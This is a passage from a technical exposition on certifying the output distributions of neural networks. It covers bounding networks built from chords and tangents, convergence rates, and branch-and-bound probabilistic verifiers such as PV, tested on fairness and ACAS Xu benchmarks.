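For example, take f(x1, x2) = tanh(x1) − tanh(x2), with both inputs between 0 and 2. The second neuron has weight −1, so f_up is the upper bound on tanh(x1) minus the lower bound on tanh(x2). At x1 = x2 = 0.885, the true output is 0, but f_up is 0.885 − 0.674 = 0.211 and f_low is −0.211. The errors in the two tanh bounds add up even though both neurons apply tanh to the same value.

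Under this rule, a single bounding network usually contains both an upper and a lower version of the neurons in its earlier layers, because a neuron may have a positive weight to one neuron in the next layer and a negative weight to another.

The bounds must also stay inside the ranges computed at the start, because the next layer's pieces are valid only there. Kofnov (2025) proves that they do in his doctoral thesis, *Distribution Recovery in Probabilistic Loops*. The chords and tangents agree with the activation at both ends of its range and never decrease in between. In the tanh example, both bounds run from 0 to 0.964, as tanh does, so the next neuron never receives a value outside its computed range.

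Kofnov and colleagues tested the construction on a tanh version of their Iris classifier. They plotted the Setosa output and its two bounding networks as surfaces over the two inputs, once with five segments for each convex or concave part and once with ten. With ten segments, the three surfaces look almost identical. The network is small, though, and the error can only be judged by eye from the plot.

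### Why the activations must be monotone

Connecting the layers relies on the fact that a larger input never gives a smaller output. If σ is non-decreasing and z_low ≤ z ≤ z_up, then

σ_low(z_low) ≤ σ(z_low) ≤ σ(z) ≤ σ(z_up) ≤ σ_up(z_up).

The outer inequalities hold because σ_low and σ_up enclose σ. The inner ones hold because σ is monotone, and they can fail for a function such as the square. For example, if z is −1 and its upper bound is 0.5, squaring gives 1 for z but only 0.25 for the bound.

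Kofnov and colleagues handle non-monotone functions by rebuilding them from monotone parts. For example, x² = |x|², and |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). ReLU is monotone, and squaring is increasing on the nonnegative numbers. The sign rule handles the minus sign in ReLU(−x). If the true value of x is −1 and its bounds are −1.2 and 0.5, the upper bound on |x| is ReLU(0.5) + ReLU(1.2) = 1.7, so the upper bound on x² is 1.7² = 2.89. This bound is valid but loose, since the true value of x² is 1.

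Products follow from squares:

x1·x2 = ½ · [(x1 + x2)² − x1² − x2²].

An upper bound on the product uses an upper bound on the first square and lower bounds on the other two. The three squares depend on the same inputs, but interval bound propagation treats them as unrelated. If x1 and x2 both lie between 0 and 1, it bounds the product between −1 and 2 instead of between 0 and 1. The bounds on later layers must then account for this wider range.

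The maximum of two values needs only ReLUs:

max(x1, x2) = ½ · (x1 + x2 + |x1 − x2|).

This lets us include max-pooling, a common step in convolutional networks that keeps the largest of several neighbouring values. The maximum of x1 and x2 never decreases when either grows, so we can take the maximum of their upper bounds as f_up and the maximum of their lower bounds as f_low. Applying the sign rule to every part of the formula instead would lose accuracy, because x1 and x2 each appear with both signs.

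For scores x1, …, xn, the logarithm of the softmax has a simple form:

log softmaxᵢ = xᵢ − log(e^x1 + … + e^xn).

The subnetwork applies the exponential function to every score, adds the results, takes the logarithm, subtracts it from xᵢ, and applies the exponential function again. Exponential and logarithm are both increasing, and chords and tangents can enclose them like any other activation. (Kofnov and colleagues print the sum as starting at i, but it has to include every score.)

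Dependence between the parts can again make the result loose. The score xᵢ appears once by itself and once inside the sum, with opposite signs, so the upper bound on the softmax value uses the score's upper bound in one place and its lower bound in the other. With two scores that both lie between 0 and 1, the upper bound on the first softmax value can reach e/2, or about 1.36, although the true maximum is 0.73 and no softmax value exceeds 1. Finer segments in the earlier layers reduce this problem by tightening the bounds on each score.

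### Which activations qualify

The February 2025 preprint states Theorem 3.11 for activations that are continuous, non-decreasing and piecewise differentiable. In the abstract of the conference version, Kofnov and colleagues give a stricter condition, requiring activations to be "piecewise twice continuously differentiable". Kofnov's thesis defines this as being able to divide the neuron's range into finitely many closed intervals, on each of which the activation has a continuous second derivative. ReLU, tanh and the sigmoid function all meet this condition.

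The stricter condition excludes functions for which the tangent formula fails. The formula needs a finite slope at both ends of a segment. The square root is continuous and increasing on the interval from 0 to 1 and differentiable everywhere except at 0, but its tangent there is vertical, so the formula can't be used at that point. The thesis also uses the second derivative to bound the error of the chords and tangents, which determines how fast the bounding networks approach f.

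The stricter condition is still not quite enough, because the algorithm also requires the activation to have finitely many convex, concave and linear parts. For example, the function t + t⁵·sin(1/t), set to 0 at t = 0, increases near zero and has a continuous second derivative, but its curvature changes sign infinitely often. Kofnov's lemmas therefore include this as a separate assumption. The assumption hardly matters in practice, since the usual activations have only a few such parts.

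The thesis also contains a more general existence result for any continuous activation, monotone or not. By the universal approximation theorem, for any ε > 0, some ReLU network stays within ε of f on the whole box. Subtracting ε from this network gives a lower bounding network, and adding ε gives an upper one. However, the theorem doesn't provide the network or a way to check its error, so the result is of little use for computing a band. The bounds built from chords and tangents, by contrast, are valid by construction.

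### Enclosing the input density

If the input density φ is not a piecewise polynomial, we need two piecewise polynomials with φ_low(x) ≤ φ(x) ≤ φ_up(x) on the whole box. The simplest choice is a constant on each simplex. Kofnov and colleagues divide the activation regions of the bounding networks into simplices, as small as the desired accuracy requires, and replace the density on each with a constant. For a certified band, φ_low must be no larger than the minimum of φ on each simplex, and φ_up no smaller than the maximum. Using the value of φ at the centre of each simplex would give an approximation without a guarantee.

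The logarithm of a Gaussian density is concave, so the density's minimum over a simplex is at a vertex. The maximum is at the mean if the simplex contains it. Otherwise the maximum is on the boundary, and we find it by solving a small optimisation problem. For a mixture of Gaussians, we can bound each component separately and take the weighted sum of the bounds. The result is valid but may be looser than necessary, since the components can have their maxima at different points.

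In their conference slides, Kofnov and colleagues describe a finer version that uses ReLU networks to bound the density from below and above. Both bounds are affine (polynomials of degree one) on each simplex. An affine bound can follow a slope that a constant misses, so fewer simplices may be enough, although the integrals become slightly more complicated. The lower bound may be negative where the density is small. It is still valid there, but replacing negative values with zero makes it tighter.

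### Which network goes with which density

The upper curve U of the certified band comes from the lower network, and the lower curve L comes from the upper network, because a network with larger outputs stays below a given threshold less often. Every input with f(x) ≤ y also satisfies f_low(x) ≤ y, and every input with f_up(x) ≤ y also satisfies f(x) ≤ y.

The density works in the expected direction, since a larger density gives a larger integral. To get an upper bound on F(y), we therefore integrate φ_up over the larger set, and for a lower bound we integrate φ_low over the smaller one:

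U(y) = min(1, ∫ φ_up(x) dx over all x with f_low(x) ≤ y)

L(y) = max(0, ∫ φ_low(x) dx over all x with f_up(x) ≤ y)

Both integrals involve a ReLU network and a piecewise polynomial, so the formula from Theorem 3.8 computes them exactly. The formula applies even though φ_low and φ_up usually don't integrate to 1, because it can integrate any piecewise polynomial.

The tanh neuron shows both sources of error. Its input x follows a standard normal distribution restricted to the interval from 0 to 2, with density 0.836 · e^(−x²/2). In one dimension, a simplex is an interval, so we split the input range into four intervals of length 1/2. The density decreases from 0 to 2, so its maximum on each interval is at the left end and its minimum is at the right end.

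At y = 0.5, the upper bound on tanh is at most y for x up to 0.5, and the lower bound is at most y for x up to 0.657. Then

L(0.5) = 0.5 · 0.738 ≈ 0.369

U(0.5) = 0.5 · 0.836 + 0.157 · 0.738 ≈ 0.533

The true value is F(0.5) ≈ 0.437. With the exact density and the same bounding networks, the bounds are 0.401 and 0.512, so about two thirds of the gap comes from the networks and the rest from the density. The density is concave between 0 and 1, so its chord lies below it there. Using this chord as an affine lower bound on the first interval raises L(0.5) from 0.369 to 0.393.

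The four constants of φ_low integrate to only 0.815, so the lower curve L never rises above this value, even when y exceeds every possible output. We can avoid this by bounding the probability that f(x) > y. This probability is at most the integral of φ_up over all x with f_up(x) > y, so subtracting that integral from 1 gives another lower bound on F(y). At y = 0.95, the original formula gives 0.792 and the alternative gives 0.946, while the true value is about 0.978. At y = 0.5, the original formula is better, with 0.369 against 0.242. Since both bounds are valid, we can use the larger one at each y.

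## How fast do the bounds tighten, and where might they not close?

A certified band becomes useful when more computation makes it narrower. Kofnov and colleagues prove that this is possible in their Theorem 3.13, the universal distribution approximation theorem. It applies to any continuous function f on a box, whether or not f is a neural network, and to any continuous input density on that box. For every such pair there are lower curves L₁, L₂, … and upper curves U₁, U₂, … with

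Lₙ(y) ≤ F(y) ≤ Uₙ(y) for every n and every possible output y,

and both sequences converge to F(y) wherever F is continuous. If the output has no atoms, the convergence is uniform, which means that the largest gap over all y shrinks to zero.

The theorem gives no rate, so it leaves open how much computation a given accuracy requires. The rates below are instead derived from how the bounds are constructed.

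### Dini's and Pólya's theorems

Convergence at every point doesn't imply uniform convergence. For example, the functions xⁿ converge to zero at every x in [0, 1), but each of them exceeds 1/2 at some x in that interval. The proofs use two classical theorems to establish uniform convergence, one for the bounding networks and one for the CDFs.

By Dini's theorem, if a sequence of continuous functions only moves in one direction, such as downwards, and converges to a continuous limit at every point of a closed, bounded region, then it converges uniformly there. Kofnov and colleagues apply this to the upper and lower bounds on each activation, then carry the result through the layers.

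The theorem requires every refinement to be at least as tight as the previous one at every point. This holds if we keep the old split points, as we do when we halve every segment, but it can fail otherwise. For example, going from two equal segments to three loosens the bound in the middle of the activation's range, because the tangents no longer touch the activation there. With equal segments, the bounds still converge uniformly, because their largest error shrinks with the width of the segments.

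By Pólya's theorem, if a sequence of CDFs converges at every point to a continuous CDF, the convergence is uniform. To see why, we can pick finitely many output values so that F rises by at most 0.01 from one to the next. Once U is within 0.01 of F at these values, it is within 0.02 everywhere, because U never decreases and so can't exceed its value at the next one we picked. The same argument works for L if φ_low is never negative, even though L may level off below 1. *Approximation Theorems Related to the Coupon Collector's Problem* (2010) gives the related result that if the limiting distribution has a bounded density, convergence at every point where its CDF is continuous is equivalent to uniform convergence.

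### The width inequality

Suppose we know the input density exactly and both bounding networks stay within ε of f. If f_low(x) ≤ y, then f(x) ≤ y + ε, so U(y) ≤ F(y + ε). If f(x) ≤ y − ε, then f_up(x) ≤ y, so L(y) ≥ F(y − ε). Subtracting gives

U(y) − L(y) ≤ F(y + ε) − F(y − ε).

The band at y is therefore no wider than the probability that the output falls within ε of y. If the output has a density that never exceeds M, the width is at most 2Mε, so it shrinks at least in proportion to ε.

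For the earlier tanh neuron with a restricted normal input, the output density peaks at about 1.61, so the band is at most about 3.2ε wide. The inequality gives a worst-case width, and the actual band can be much narrower. At y = 0.5, the largest errors of the one-segment bounds (0.082 and 0.176) limit the width to F(0.582) − F(0.324) ≈ 0.24, but the actual band runs from 0.401 to 0.512, which is less than half that width.

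If the bounds on the density are not exact either, their total gap adds to the width:

U(y) − L(y) ≤ F(y + ε) − F(y − ε) + ∫ (φ_up(x) − φ_low(x)) dx, with the integral over the whole box.

In their proof, Kofnov and colleagues also split the error into one term for the density and one for the set of inputs.

The band may close more slowly when the output density is unbounded. With one input, this happens whenever a smooth network has a maximum or minimum inside the input range, because many inputs near that point give almost the same output. For example, tanh(x + 1) − tanh(x − 1), with x uniform between −1 and 1, has its maximum at x = 0, and the output lies within ε of this maximum with probability about 1.25·√ε. Reducing ε to a quarter then only halves the limit on the band's width.

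The inequality also relies on an error bound that holds for every input. If we only knew that an approximating network was off by ε on average, the CDFs could differ by an amount proportional to √ε, even with a bounded output density, because a few inputs could have large errors. *Bounding Kolmogorov distances through Wasserstein and related integral probability metrics* (2022) derives such bounds for a family of distances between distributions, numbered m = 1, 2, and so on. In each bound, the distance is raised to the power 1/(m + 1), which gives the square root for m = 1.

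### What happens at an atom

At an atom y, F(y + ε) − F(y − ε) is at least the atom's probability, however small ε is. The upper curve still converges there, because F is continuous from the right and F(y + ε) therefore approaches F(y). The lower curve is only guaranteed to reach F(y − ε), which approaches the value of F just before the jump, so it can stay below F(y) by the atom's full probability.

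For example, let x be uniform between 0 and 3, and let

f(x) = tanh(g(x)), with g(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) + ReLU(x − 2).

The function g rises from 0 to 1, stays at 1 while x goes from 1 to 2, and then rises to 2. The output therefore equals tanh(1) ≈ 0.762 with probability 1/3, and F jumps from 1/3 to 2/3 at this value. Suppose we divide the correct range for the tanh neuron, from 0 to 2, into equal segments.

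With one segment, the upper bound on tanh(1) is 0.893, so at y = tanh(1) the lower curve L leaves out the entire flat stretch and equals 0.254 instead of 2/3. With three segments, the upper bound on tanh(1) is 0.789 and L rises to 0.312. As the number of segments grows through odd values, L approaches 1/3 but never exceeds it. With an even number, two segments meet at 1, the tangent touches tanh there, and L equals 2/3. Splitting at the flat value removes the problem in this example, but in a larger network we would first have to find all the flat regions.

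The error affects only a narrow range of outputs. With three segments, L leaves out the atom for y between 0.762 and 0.789 and includes it from there on, so its jump is the correct size but slightly too far to the right. *On choosing and bounding probability metrics* defines two distances between CDFs that treat this error differently. The Kolmogorov distance is the largest vertical gap, which stays at 1/3 or more here for an odd number of segments. The Lévy distance also allows a small horizontal shift. By the width inequality, L and U are always within a Lévy distance of ε from F if the density is exact, with or without atoms.

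Kofnov and colleagues write in their conclusion that the bounds converge uniformly, without repeating the condition that there are no atoms. In practice, the condition matters less than one might expect:

- A ReLU network can have atoms, but it is its own bounding network, so ε is zero. Only the density contributes to the gap, and the band closes at atoms too.
- A network with only tanh or sigmoid activations has no atoms unless it is constant, because such a function can't be flat on one region and vary elsewhere.

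The problem is therefore limited to networks that mix both kinds, such as a ReLU classifier with the softmax value as its output.

Verifiers that bound a single probability by shrinking the undecided mass face a similar restriction. Boetius and colleagues prove that their bounds converge if the output has zero probability of lying exactly on the threshold. They point out that a network has only finitely many flat regions, so moving the threshold slightly can always avoid an atom. Their proof gives no convergence rate either.

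### Halving the segments

ε shrinks at least as fast as the square of the segment width w. Let C be the largest absolute value of the activation's second derivative on the segment. By Taylor's theorem, the tangent at one end is off by at most C/2 times the squared distance from that end. The nearer end is never more than w/2 away, so the error of the two tangents is at most C·w²/8. A chord that spans a width h is off by at most C·h²/8, so the two chords, which each span w/2, are off by at most C·w²/32.

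Both limits contain w², so halving the segments cuts them fourfold. The largest errors for tanh between 0 and 2 follow this pattern once the segments are short enough:

| Equal segments | Upper bound (tangents) | Lower bound (chords) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.176 | 0.082 |
| 2 | 0.060 | 0.023 |
| 4 | 0.022 | 0.0060 |
| 8 | 0.0059 | 0.0015 |

The first steps reduce the error by less than a factor of four because the curvature of tanh changes a lot within a long segment. The rate also depends on the activation being smooth. For the square root on the interval from 0 to h, the chord differs from the function by at most √h/4, so halving h reduces this maximum error by a factor of only about 1.4. The stricter condition in Kofnov and colleagues' conference version excludes such cases.

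### How errors grow through the layers

An error in one layer passes through the weights of the next. Let e be the largest error in a layer's outputs, and let A be the largest sum of absolute weights entering any neuron of the next layer. The bounds on that neuron's pre-activation are then off by at most A·e. Tanh has a slope of at most 1, so it doesn't amplify this error, but its piecewise linear bound adds an error η of its own:

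new error ≤ η + A·e.

After three tanh layers, the error is at most η·(1 + A + A²), and a final linear layer multiplies this bound by A. With 12 neurons per layer and weights of size 0.5, A is 6 and the total is 258η. Offsetting this factor takes about 16 times as many segments, since the error falls with the square of their number. The factor doesn't depend on the width of the segments, so halving the width still cuts the limit on ε fourfold, but the limit starts much higher for a deep network with large weights. The estimate is pessimistic because it assumes that all errors add up and that every neuron operates where tanh is steepest.

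### How fast the density bounds close

The simplest bounds on the density are constant on each cell of a grid. For example, if the density is 2x on the interval from 0 to 1 and the interval is divided into N equal cells, the largest and smallest values on each cell differ by 2/N. The gap between φ_up and φ_low, integrated over the interval, is therefore also 2/N. Doubling the number of cells halves this gap, whereas doubling the number of segments in an activation's bounds cuts their error to a quarter.

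If the density of a single input only rises or only falls, the total gap is the cell width times the difference between the density's largest and smallest values. In the earlier tanh neuron example, the restricted normal density falls from 0.836 to 0.113, so four cells of width 0.5 give a gap of 0.5 · 0.723 ≈ 0.36. Eight cells would halve the gap to 0.18.

Bounding the probability that the output exceeds y, then subtracting the result from 1, gives a second pair of bounds that limits the effect of the gap. For f(x) = x and the density 2x, the direct bounds are 2y/N apart at each grid point y, and the second pair is 2(1 − y)/N apart. Using the tighter pair at each y keeps the band no wider than 1/N.

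With d inputs and N cells along each side, the grid has N to the power d cells. Let the inputs be independent, each with density 2x. The total gap is then (1 + 1/N)^d − (1 − 1/N)^d, or about 2d/N. A gap of 0.01 takes

- 200 cells for one input,
- 160,000 cells for two inputs, and
- 216 million cells for three inputs.

This density is a polynomial, so it does not need to be approximated, but the same growth affects densities that do. Each cell also has to be split into simplices before the integration. Affine bounds, which Kofnov and colleagues describe in their slides, help considerably. With N cells per side, their gap for a smooth density shrinks as 1/N², so multiplying N by ten makes the gap about a hundred times smaller. The total number of cells still grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

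### More segments also mean more regions

Finer bounds on the activations make the exact integration more expensive, because every change of slope adds a boundary in the input space. The first layer of the ReLU Iris classifier, with 12 neurons and two inputs, makes at most 79 regions. In the tanh version with five segments on each side of zero, the upper bound on a neuron has up to 16 straight pieces, so the neuron contributes 15 lines. These lines are parallel because they all depend on the same pre-activation. Counting one region, plus one for every line and one for every crossing, gives at most

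1 + 12 · 15 + 66 · 15² = 15,031 regions,

where 66 is the number of pairs of neurons. With ten segments, each neuron contributes 30 lines and the maximum is 59,761. In two dimensions, about four times as many regions thus buy a fourfold smaller error. With d inputs, doubling the segments can multiply the regions from the first layer by about 2^d, which is 32 for five inputs. The count covers only the upper versions of the neurons, although a bounding network usually needs the lower versions as well.

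Deeper layers divide these regions further. In the worst case that Kofnov and colleagues cite, the number of regions grows as the width of the network raised to the power of inputs times layers. For two inputs and three layers of 12 neurons, that is 12⁶, or almost three million. Typical networks have far fewer regions. In *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) prove a bound whose formula doesn't include the network's depth. For random weights and biases, the average number of regions per unit of volume is at most (T · number of neurons)ⁿ/n!, where n is the number of inputs and T is a constant that depends on the gradient sizes and the bias distribution.

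Hanin and Rolnick also trained networks on handwritten digits and counted the regions on two-dimensional slices of the input space. The count started near half the square of the number of neurons and changed little during training. By this rule, a ReLU network with 36 neurons and two inputs would have about 650 regions. The rule is only a rough guide for bounding networks, because the theorem assumes that no two neurons share weights, and the ReLUs that replace a single tanh neuron all share the same weights.

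### The published pictures of refinement

Judged by eye, the plots of the tanh Iris classifier fit the fourfold rate. The upper and lower networks are visibly separate from the original output at five segments and nearly indistinguishable from it at ten.

Kofnov and colleagues' conference slides contain two longer series of plots, one for the sigmoid function with 4, 8, 20 and 36 subsegments and one for a whole network with 4, 12, 24 and 48. The bounds move closer to the original function at each step, but the slides give no error figures, and the later improvements are hard to see in a plot. For example, if the sigmoid's subsegments divide the plotted range from −6 to 6 equally, the largest tangent error falls from about 0.06 with 4 subsegments to about 0.001 with 36, which is too small to see on an axis from 0 to 1.

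All these pictures show the functions f_low, f and f_up. The preprint has no plot or table of how the band around F narrows for a tanh network as the number of segments grows. It measures band widths only for networks with piecewise linear activations, for which the bounding networks are exact, so those widths don't test the chords and tangents.

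## How do verifiers bound a single output probability?

A certified band covers every threshold at once. If we only need the probability that the output meets one condition, such as f(X) ≤ y for a fixed y, we can also get certified bounds from a verifier. The verifier divides the input space into parts and tries to prove that all inputs in a part satisfy the condition, or that none do. The total probability of the good parts, where all inputs satisfy it, is a lower bound on the probability we want. One minus the total probability of the bad parts, where none do, is an upper bound. The gap between the two bounds is the total probability of the remaining parts, called the undecided mass.

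To shrink the gap, the verifier splits the undecided parts and tries again. This method is called branch and bound, and many worst-case verifiers also use it. A worst-case verifier stops with a counterexample when it finds one bad part, but here a bad part only lowers the upper bound and the search continues.

### Undecided mass in the distance network

Take the distance network f(x1, x2) = |x1 − x2| with uniform inputs on the unit square and the condition f(x1, x2) ≤ 1/2. A 4 × 4 grid has 16 cells, each with probability 1/16:

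- In the 10 cells on or next to the diagonal x1 = x2, the inputs differ by at most 1/2. The lower bound is 10/16 = 0.625.
- In the 2 far corner cells, they differ by at least 1/2, with equality at a single point that has no probability. The upper bound is 14/16 = 0.875.
- The other 4 cells contain inputs of both kinds, so the undecided mass is 4/16 = 0.25.

Finer grids close in on the true value, 0.75:

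| Grid | Good cells | Bad cells | Undecided cells | Bounds on F(1/2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 10 | 2 | 4 | 0.625 to 0.875 |
| 8 × 8 | 44 | 12 | 8 | 0.6875 to 0.8125 |
| 16 × 16 | 184 | 56 | 16 | 0.71875 to 0.78125 |

Branch and bound doesn't check all these cells, because it splits only the undecided ones. Going from the 4 × 4 to the 8 × 8 grid takes 16 new checks instead of 64.

The undecided cells lie along the boundary where the inputs differ by exactly 1/2. Halving the cells' side length doubles the number of undecided cells and quarters the area of each, so the undecided mass halves. With d inputs, the boundary usually has d − 1 dimensions, and halving the undecided mass takes about 2^(d−1) times as many cells, or 16 times as many for five inputs.

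Each run bounds the output CDF F at one threshold, and runs at other thresholds bound more points on the curve. Since F never decreases, these bounds also constrain its values in between. For example, the 8 × 8 grid proves that F(0.6) is at least 0.6875. A verifier that stores each cell's output range can reuse the ranges for another threshold, but the small cells will be in the wrong place because it made them along the boundary for the first threshold.

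### Linear bound propagation

Interval bound propagation can prove every good and bad cell in the table, but its bounds quickly become too loose on larger networks. Most of the verifiers below instead use linear bound propagation, usually CROWN. Linear bound propagation bounds the network on each part between two affine functions of the input rather than two numbers.

The method starts from a range [l, u] for each neuron's pre-activation z. If l is at least 0, ReLU(z) equals z, and if u is at most 0, it equals zero. Neither case causes any error. If l is negative and u is positive, the neuron is unstable, and two straight lines enclose it:

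s·z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l), for any slope s between 0 and 1.

The method works backwards from the output, replacing each neuron with one of its lines until only the inputs remain. It chooses the line by the sign of the neuron's coefficient, as with the bounding networks.

On the whole unit square, both pre-activations of the distance network lie between −1 and 1, so the upper line is (z + 1)/2. Adding the two lines gives

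(x1 − x2 + 1)/2 + (x2 − x1 + 1)/2 = 1.

The inputs cancel, and the upper bound equals the true maximum, whereas interval bound propagation gives a looser bound of 2. For the lower bound, using slope 1 for the first neuron and slope 0 for the second gives x1 − x2. As the parts get smaller, fewer neurons are unstable and the bounds tighten. Boetius and colleagues prove that the gap between CROWN's lower and upper bounds on a fully connected ReLU network shrinks to zero as a box shrinks to a point.

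### PROVEN: one relaxation without splitting

An early method turned linear bounds directly into probability bounds. Weng, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *PROVEN*, studied a classifier's margin g, which is the score of the predicted class minus the score of a rival class. If g_low and g_up are linear bounds on g, then for every threshold a

P(g_low(X) > a) ≤ P(g(X) > a) ≤ P(g_up(X) > a).

The argument is the same as for bounding networks, but affine functions are much easier to handle. For example, an affine function of Gaussian inputs is itself Gaussian, so both outer probabilities have a simple formula. Worst-case verifiers already compute the coefficients, so the probability bounds require almost no extra computation. The affine bounds only hold up to a certain size of perturbation, so for unbounded noise we also have to account for the probability of larger perturbations.

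Random noise is easier to tolerate than worst-case noise because its effects partly cancel. Suppose g_low equals 1 plus 0.1 times the noise on each of 100 inputs, and each input's noise lies between −ε and ε. In the worst case, every input has noise −ε, and g_low stays positive only if ε is below 0.1. If the noise is independent and uniform, its total effect has a standard deviation of about 0.58ε, so g_low is positive with probability at least 99.99 percent for ε up to about 0.47.

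Gains in practice are smaller, partly because the linear bounds loosen as ε grows. Requiring a probability of 99.99 percent instead of certainty let Weng and colleagues certify noise levels up to 78.9 percent higher for small networks and 32.8 percent for large ones. The 99.99 percent, which they call a confidence level, is the probability that the prediction stays the same under the noise, not the chance that the bound is correct.

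Without splitting, PROVEN can't improve a loose result. For the distance network on the whole square, the linear bounds x1 − x2 and 1 show only that the output exceeds 1/2 with a probability between 0.125 and 1, so F(1/2) is between 0 and 0.875.

### PV: splitting the input space into boxes

Two earlier verifiers already refined a partition of the input space, as Boetius and colleagues describe. FairSquare, from 2017, divides it into boxes and uses a solver for logical formulas to find new ones. SpaceScanner, from 2020, divides it into polytopes by running the network on concrete inputs and recording the conditions that each run satisfies. PV replaces these expensive steps with simple bisection and CROWN, which can process many boxes in parallel:

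1. Start with the whole input space as one box and with the bounds 0 and 1.
2. Select the boxes with the largest probability.
3. Bound the output on each selected box with CROWN.
4. Add the probability of the good boxes to the lower bound, subtract that of the bad boxes from the upper bound, and discard both.
5. Split each remaining selected box along one input and return to step 2.

Boxes are convenient because, for independent inputs, the probability of a box is a product of one-dimensional probabilities. PV can also handle correlated Gaussian inputs by writing them as an affine function of independent ones and adding this function to the network as a first layer. If an input has no upper limit, PV splits its range at 0, then 1, 2, 4 and so on. The last box remains unbounded, but its probability soon becomes negligible, so PV doesn't need to cut off the distribution's tails.

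PV can also combine several probabilities, for example to check whether a hiring network satisfies demographic parity. This fairness criterion commonly requires the acceptance rate of a disadvantaged group to be at least 0.8 times that of an advantaged group. Suppose each group makes up half of the population. If PV proves that a random person is both disadvantaged and accepted with probability at least 0.20, and both advantaged and accepted with probability at most 0.24, then the ratio of the acceptance rates is at least 0.20/0.24, or about 0.83, so the network satisfies the criterion.

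Computing such probabilities exactly is #P-hard, but the bounds are valid whenever the algorithm stops. PV is also complete if there are no ties, the output has no atom at the threshold, and three further conditions hold:

- The output bounds must close as a box shrinks.
- The splitting rule must not neglect any input forever.
- The algorithm must eventually select every box that has positive probability.

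Selecting the most probable boxes and halving their longest side satisfies the last two conditions. In their experiments, Boetius and colleagues instead used a faster rule that estimates with interval bound propagation which split would help most. The bounds are valid under either rule, but their completeness proof doesn't cover the faster one. Halving the longest side at every k-th split restores the completeness guarantee at a similar speed.

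### PV's results on fairness and collision avoidance

Boetius and colleagues ran PV on a desktop computer without a graphics card. They first compared it with FairSquare on FairSquare's benchmark, which has tiny networks with two or three inputs. PV solved four more problems than FairSquare within 15 minutes. On the problems both tools solved, PV's median time was 4 seconds and FairSquare's was 44 seconds.

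The harder benchmark uses US census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. PV checks demographic parity between the sexes for a network with ten neurons and between one and eight inputs. Since all inputs are discrete, one can also try every combination. This was faster than PV for up to three inputs, but eight inputs have 2.4 billion combinations. PV solved each problem with up to seven inputs in less than 30 minutes and exceeded the one-hour limit with eight. For four inputs, networks with up to 10,000 neurons took about as long to verify as small ones. However, according to the paper, larger networks brought no benefit on this dataset and may not have had more complicated decision boundaries.

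ACAS Xu is a collision avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. It consists of 45 networks, each with five inputs and six layers of 50 neurons. The test below uses the rule that "clear of conflict" must not get the worst score of the five advisories when the other aircraft is far away and slow. Inputs are drawn uniformly from the region where this rule applies. The last column gives exact violation rates from ProVe_SLR, an earlier verifier for uniform inputs, which ran on more powerful hardware.

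| Network | PV after 10 seconds | PV after 1 minute | PV after 1 hour | Exact rate and time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N4,3 | 0.17% to 2.92% | 0.61% to 2.26% | 1.12% to 1.75% | 1.43% (8 h 46 min) |
| N4,9 | 0.00% to 3.31% | 0.00% to 1.55% | 0.08% to 0.29% | 0.15% (12 h 21 min) |
| N5,8 | 0.90% to 4.13% | 1.55% to 3.10% | 1.97% to 2.57% | 2.20% (4 h 35 min) |

Based on the geometry of the boundary, halving the gap with five inputs should take about 16 times as many boxes, so running 60 times as long should shrink the gap by a factor of about 2.8. Between one minute and one hour, the gap shrank by a factor of 2.6 for N4,3 and N5,8, close to this estimate, but by more than 7 for N4,9.

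A further test perturbed two of the five inputs around 25 reference points and bounded the probability of each advisory. PV took 21 seconds per problem on average. SpaceScanner's reported average was 33 minutes on better hardware, but for different reference points, because the original data are not public. The conference version, *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2025), describes an overall reduction in runtime from tens of minutes to tens of seconds.

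### Regression trees that follow the boundary

Li and colleagues use samples to find the boundary between good and bad inputs, which bisection ignores. They then cut the input space along this boundary into boxes they call probabilistic hulls. In each round, their algorithm picks the undecided hull with the largest probability and draws random points inside it. If it finds both good and bad points, it favours points whose outputs are close to the boundary. It then fits a regression tree, a model that repeatedly cuts the space so that the points in each part have similar values. The parts become the new hulls, and CROWN checks each of them.

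The random points only determine where to cut. The proof comes from CROWN, so an unlucky sample can slow the algorithm down but can't make the bounds wrong.

This helps, for example, with a tanh neuron whose input lies between 0 and 2. The condition tanh(x) ≤ 0.5 holds up to x ≈ 0.5493. Bisection cuts at 1, then 0.5, then 0.75, and so on. A tree might cut at 0.55 immediately, which settles everything above that point. The part below is still undecided, however, because the inputs between 0.5493 and 0.55 violate the condition. Li and colleagues saw the same problem in their experiments, where some hulls barely touched the boundary but still needed many splits.

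The algorithm searches only a bounded region, but its bounds hold for the whole Gaussian input distribution because it treats everything outside that region as undecided.

In theory, the algorithm stops when the total probability of the undecided hulls falls below a tolerance. In the experiments, it stopped when no undecided hull had a probability above a set threshold, so many low-probability hulls could still add up to a wide gap between the lower and upper bounds.

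Li and colleagues compared the method with ProbStar, a tool that carries probabilistic sets through the network layer by layer, and with basic branch and bound, which always halves the longest side:

| Benchmark | Hulls: gap | Hulls: time | Comparison: gap | Comparison: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, 9 networks | 0.015 to 0.076 | 47 to 386 s | ProbStar: 0.046 to 0.120 | 145 to 747 s |
| Rocket lander, 4 cases | 0.079 to 0.652 | 13 to 34 s | ProbStar: 0.357 to 0.832 | 117 to 225 s |
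| Tanh versions of ACAS Xu, 9 networks | 0.014 to 0.078 | 60 to 1,339 s | Basic branch and bound: 0.016 to 0.232 | 1,020 to 1,800 s |

The hull method had the smaller gap in every case. The times in the first two rows are less informative, because the hull method ran on a GPU and ProbStar could only use the CPU. On the ACAS Xu networks, the hull method always had the better lower bound, but ProbStar had the better upper bound on eight of the nine. If both tools are sound, combining the hull method's lower bound with ProbStar's upper bound gives a tighter result on those eight networks than either tool alone.

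The rocket lander network, which controls the landing of a rocket stage, has nine inputs and five hidden layers of 20 neurons each. In the hardest case, the gap between the bounds was still 0.65, too wide to establish much about the network's safety. The algorithm stopped once every undecided hull had a probability of at most 0.001, so at least 650 such hulls must have remained.

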